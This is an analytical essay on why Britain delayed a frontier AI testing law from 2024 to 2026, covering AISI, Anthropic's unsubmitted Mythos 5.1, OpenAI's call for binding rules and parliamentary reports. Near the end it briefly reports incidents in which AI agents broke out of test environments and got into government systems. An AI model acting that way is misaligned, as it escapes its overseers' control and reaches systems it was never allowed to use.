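Companies cooperated with AISI, and at least one explained why. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that Britain had built one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". His remark, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, supports the ministers who said that companies worked with AISI because it was good at its job. He also said that Anthropic gave access when the time came for tests, as companies do under a voluntary system.

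Companies may have learned as much from Kyle's manner towards them as from his promises. He said ministers should show "a bit of sense of humility" when dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and should use the "statecraft" they had once reserved for other countries. In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority after finding the regulator's plans for promoting growth insufficient. A company that weighed these signals against the talk of binding rules could reasonably have concluded that ministers would negotiate before they legislated. That is an inference, and it does not show that companies asked for the delay. In February 2025 unnamed Labour sources attributed the delay to ministers' own fears about investment.

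### The model that AISI did not test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Paul Jones, 2026), which credits the Financial Times with the story, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic gave the model only to American organisations for vetting. The company wrote in its announcement, which Jones quotes, that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

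Anthropic had built the model for work in cyber security and the life sciences, two fields in which AISI looks for dangerous abilities. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, adds that the company limited the model to approved partners because its safeguards were relaxed. The limit reduced the danger to the public, but it also meant that AISI did not get to test a model whose users would meet fewer refusals than the public did, and whose abilities it had most reason to measure.

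Anthropic faced no penalty, because it had broken no British rule. The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer".

The evidence suggests that Anthropic was influenced more by the US government than by ministers backing away from compulsory testing. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and had now withdrawn the request. Reuters received no immediate response to its requests for comment.

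An American request would explain Anthropic's decision, but in the same week AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, whose cyber abilities OpenAI itself rated "critical", according to Jones. Perhaps the request came too late to affect Astra, or the two companies understood it differently. Nobody has published the request's text or date.

The law Kyle described in 2024 might not have helped. If it had covered only models released in Britain, it might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If it had covered the model anyway, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the British law or the US government's request. If it had accepted American tests instead, British officials would have depended on Washington for the results.

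These doubts weaken the episode as an argument for that particular law, but they do not show that Britain could safely rely on goodwill. AISI lost access to an important model without anyone in Britain deciding that it should, and ministers had no legal power to demand it back.

### OpenAI asks for binding rules

In the second week of September OpenAI asked the US Congress to make safety rules for AI developers mandatory. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the proposals, which include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "evaluation gates" before deployment. The rules would depend on what a model could do. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented the request as a reversal of the company's position. Days later OpenAI called for binding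 rules in Britain as well.

A gate ordinarily means a point that a model cannot pass until it has met some requirement. So by the autumn of 2026, one of the companies that Kyle had tried to reassure about his proposed testing duty was asking Congress for stricter rules.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons as well as safety ones. A single national law can spare a company from following different rules in each American state, and a large developer can pay for independent assessments more easily than a new competitor can. A company may also support regulation in principle and then fight over the details, so OpenAI's call is weak evidence of how it would have responded to an actual bill. The call still weakens the assumption behind much of the delay, that a British law would drive frontier developers away. Reynolds could still point to the risk of offending the US government, but he could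 no longer assume that every leading company would object.

### Researchers prepare for a bill

Researchers had taken the 2024 promise seriously enough to work on the details. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a narrow law for well-resourced developers of highly capable models, and thought ministers should leave technical matters such as thresholds and testing methods to expert bodies that could revise them. Unlike Kyle, it wanted the bill to cover monitoring and incident reporting after release, because many dangers depend on who uses a model and for what.

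It also advised that ministers "should not rush the bill" and should prioritise getting the details right. It argued that frontier systems then posed only limited cyber, biological and national security risks, so there was no case yet for restrictive rules, and that the law should first help the government prepare for stronger models.

Of all the outside advice, this came closest to endorsing ministers' slower course. But in return for the delay, the institute wanted thorough consultation on the bill, a published roadmap for the rest of AI law during the same parliament, and a clear timeline for any second bill, so that developers and the public would know what to expect. The government delayed but did none of these things while Starmer was in office.

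Two of the institute's warnings proved accurate. It said that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had been less effective because it never became independent as planned, and it urged ministers not to repeat the mistake with AISI. It also cautioned against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security. Five months later Kyle renamed AISI and told an audience in Munich that it would not look into bias.

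By December 2024 a group at Oxford was treating the law as a near certainty. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts about how the law could affect companies abroad, and describes the government as "currently in the process of developing a bill". Six weeks earlier Kyle had promised legislation within a year, so the group had good reason to call the bill "forthcoming".

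They wanted Britain to act at once. Few countries had legislated on frontier AI, so a well-designed British law could become the model for others. They hoped for a "London Effect", in which foreign developers would follow British standards outside Britain too. They also thought predictable rules would help growth. British firms mostly build specialised systems or products on top of other companies' models. A frontier law would put the burden on large international developers and let British businesses use their models with less worry about safety.

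This was a fuller version of Kyle's economic argument, and it conflicts with the one ministers adopted in 2025. Ministers worried mostly about whether large developers would invest in Britain, while Caputo and colleagues focused on the far larger number of firms that would buy from those developers. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more depends on how many developers a modest testing duty would deter.

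The Oxford group also addressed the problem that Mythos 5.1 later exposed. It advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where it could, but to keep a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would apply to a foreign company if its systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Such a clause would have covered Mythos 5.1 if the model could have had those effects on Britain, wherever its users were, though enforcing it against Washington's wishes would have been difficult. For developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the group suggested free evaluations and safety certificates as an incentive to take part.

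### Researchers explain why there was none

Less than four weeks after the Oxford paper, Starmer gave his "test first" speech. By the summer of 2025 researchers had begun trying to explain the government's hesitancy over the law. In June Marina Jirotka, a professor at Oxford, and Keri Grieman, a researcher on the RoboTIPS project, attributed it to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". Jirotka and Grieman (2025) noted that Britain was not alone, as the EU was discussing whether to soften its AI Act less than a year after it entered into force, and the US House of Representatives had narrowly approved a ten-year block on state AI rules.

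Ritchie and colleagues were more cautious a month later, writing that Labour had promised to close the gap in frontier regulation but was "yet to do so". They suggested that fear of losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily move elsewhere, was "one possible reason". They still called for a regulator, but they no longer wrote as though a law was on its way.

They report that the government said in the 2024 King's Speech that it would "establish the appropriate legislation", mistakenly leaving out the preceding words "seek to". If specialists writing a careful history could remember the sentence as a firm commitment, most other readers probably did too. The softer wording gave ministers more freedom without lowering expectations by much, which may help explain why people later felt that the government had broken a promise.

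Another critic told a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the consultation on the planned bill was now rumoured to be delayed until the new year. Even if the bill appeared, the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. The witness also complained that the government had no plan for the wide range of present risks described in the International AI Safety Report, which it had commissioned. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had been unable to tell what ministers disliked in the Paris declaration.

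Some of the sharpest warnings of 2026 came from inside the companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he believed the company was trying its best. But he said it did not yet have a plan to keep superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions, Jones reports. Neither man was discussing British policy, but their remarks matter to it because ministers were relying on the companies to judge for themselves when a model was too dangerous to release.

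By December 2026 the government and part of the debate had turned to international action. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using Britain's G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warns that this needs the support of the United States and China. Two years earlier, the Oxford group had wanted a British law to set an example for other countries. Burnham was instead starting with international action, with no British frontier law in place.

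### Parliament changes its mind about waiting

Parliamentary committees had themselves once been in no hurry to regulate AI. Ritchie and colleagues record that in 2016 the Commons science committee wanted careful scrutiny of AI but more study before regulation. Two years later a Lords committee called many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It judged existing rules sufficient and proposed a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them.

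ChatGPT changed how MPs talked about AI. In a 2023 Commons debate, the Conservative MP Damian Collins argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. Before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee told the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators proved to lack powers. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, also worried that the regulators had too little money to hold the largest developers to account. Labour's manifesto then promised more than the committee's conditional request, so MPs who might have kept pressing for a law had reason to wait for the government's own.

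MPs were slow to notice that the AI bill was not coming. None of those who questioned Peter Kyle on 13 January 2025 asked about it. By December 2025 Chi Onwurah, who had succeeded Greg Clark as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had lost patience and summed up Liz Kendall's evasive answer about a bill as "a no". More than 100 parliamentarians joined a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

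Lord Holmes of Richmond had argued against "wait and see" since before Labour took office. He wanted a cross-sector law and had introduced his own bill to set up an AI authority. He based his case on the harm AI was already doing to people who had no obvious place to complain, rather than on forecasts about future models. His case was also easier for ministers to argue against than the narrow manifesto promise, as Baroness Lloyd's reply to him in June 2026 showed.

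Parliament had not settled on one AI law by September 2026, when members were pursuing two very different ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI law with duties that increased with risk, mandatory transparency and a single independent regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said of AI that "we are unprepared to deal with its consequences however potentially dire they may be" (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). Sobel was also proposing a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to restrict its possible precursors.

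Heaton observes that the committee's plan resembles the EU's AI Act. Labour had never promised anything like it. The private member's bill would ban a technology that nobody had yet built. Kyle's testing duty was more modest than either. Parliamentarians who had first expected a small law were asking for much larger ones after two years without any.

### The ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to frontier models in a report, writing that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and identifying ten gaps. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, were Labour MPs, so ministers could not dismiss the report as the opposition's work.

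Some of these concern the period before release. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, the state has no statutory right to examine a model, and no one independently verifies companies' safety claims. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. They also face too few controls on how they train, contain and internally use a model. A test just before release would come too late to address internal use, because a company can run a powerful system on its own computers for months before selling it.

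The other gaps concern what happens when something goes wrong. Companies do not have to report incidents, and ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Safeguards are too weak for releases that a developer cannot reverse, such as open-weight models. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

Kyle's 2024 bill would have closed the gap on access. AISI's tests would have given the government some independent check on safety claims, and a law enforcing the Seoul promises might have required evidence before release. But Kyle had proposed nothing on incidents, redress, whistleblowers, internal use or halting a release, so the law that ministers had put off would have covered only part of the committee's list.

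The committee recommended five approaches together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm is broader than a duty to submit to tests, because a company could pass every test and still breach it. It would also be harder to define. The committee had found that nobody had set out which harms were acceptable, and a court would need some answer to that before deciding whether a developer had done enough.

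It also wanted a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The Tony Blair Institute had asked for a similar strategy in September 2024, to accompany a narrow bill. Two years later the government had produced neither the strategy nor the bill.

Byrne's committee, like the government, made its case in terms of growth. Citing OECD estimates, it said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. It argued that the country would not adopt AI widely unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, had damaged that trust. Kyle had also argued in 2024 that adoption depended on trust, before ministers began to describe regulation mainly as slowing growth.

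The committee was less persuasive on how Britain could enforce its list. It acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law, and that open-weight models are hard to control once anyone can download them. A power to halt deployment would work best on companies that want to keep selling services in Britain, and would do little about a Chinese model already on people's computers.

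Byrne could expect the government's reply by mid-January 2027. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and compared AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, Business Quarter reported. The next day Reynolds gave part of the government's reply to Byrne early, on television, by rejecting a British law to require such access. Metreweli had not explicitly asked for a law, but she evidently did not think the existing arrangement was enough.

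### The same words, read in opposite ways

Disagreements between these audiences often began with a single phrase. The Tony Blair Institute predicted one in September 2024, when it warned that the name "AI bill" could mislead because it suggested a law covering every kind of AI. It proposed "frontier-AI safety bill" or "AISI bill" instead. Ministers and MPs kept the short name, so Kendall could answer Onwurah's question about "an AI Bill" in December 2025 without saying what had happened to the narrower frontier AI bill.

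Readers also disagreed about Kyle limiting regulation to "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". The Tony Blair Institute thought current models did not justify strict rules, a view that supported such a limit. The witness who complained about ChatGPT took the phrase to mean that the government would exempt every system people were using. They were worried about different dangers, and the phrase favoured those who feared future catastrophes over those who wanted help with present harm.

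The phrase's limit to the models of "tomorrow" was also temporary. By September 2026 OpenAI was rating one of its own models "critical" for cyber security, so at least some of the systems that "tomorrow" referred to in 2024 had arrived. A law drafted on Kyle's terms would by then have applied to models on sale, and companies that had found the limit reassuring in 2024 would have been much less reassured by it.

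Almost everyone accepted that AISI was "not a regulator", but they drew opposite conclusions. The Tony Blair Institute saw this as a strength, arguing that companies trusted AISI as an independent technical body and would trust it less if it could punish them. Byrne's committee used nearly the same words to describe a weakness, because an institute that depends on cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model or make a company act on its findings.

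The Tony Blair Institute thought Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI, with AISI supplying the science. Ministers kept AISI's scientific role, which companies liked, but never set up a regulator to use what it learned. By 2026 they were citing AISI's good relations with companies as a reason not to change anything.

In mid-September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) read this as a sign that rules for frontier developers were possible. Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, went further that month and told readers that formal regulation was coming, much as the law firms had told their clients in 2024. Three weeks later, Breese found the government struggling to agree on how far any rules should go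 or which risks they should address. The spokesperson's statement was consistent with all three accounts, because it rejected only the assumption that the existing rules would always be enough.
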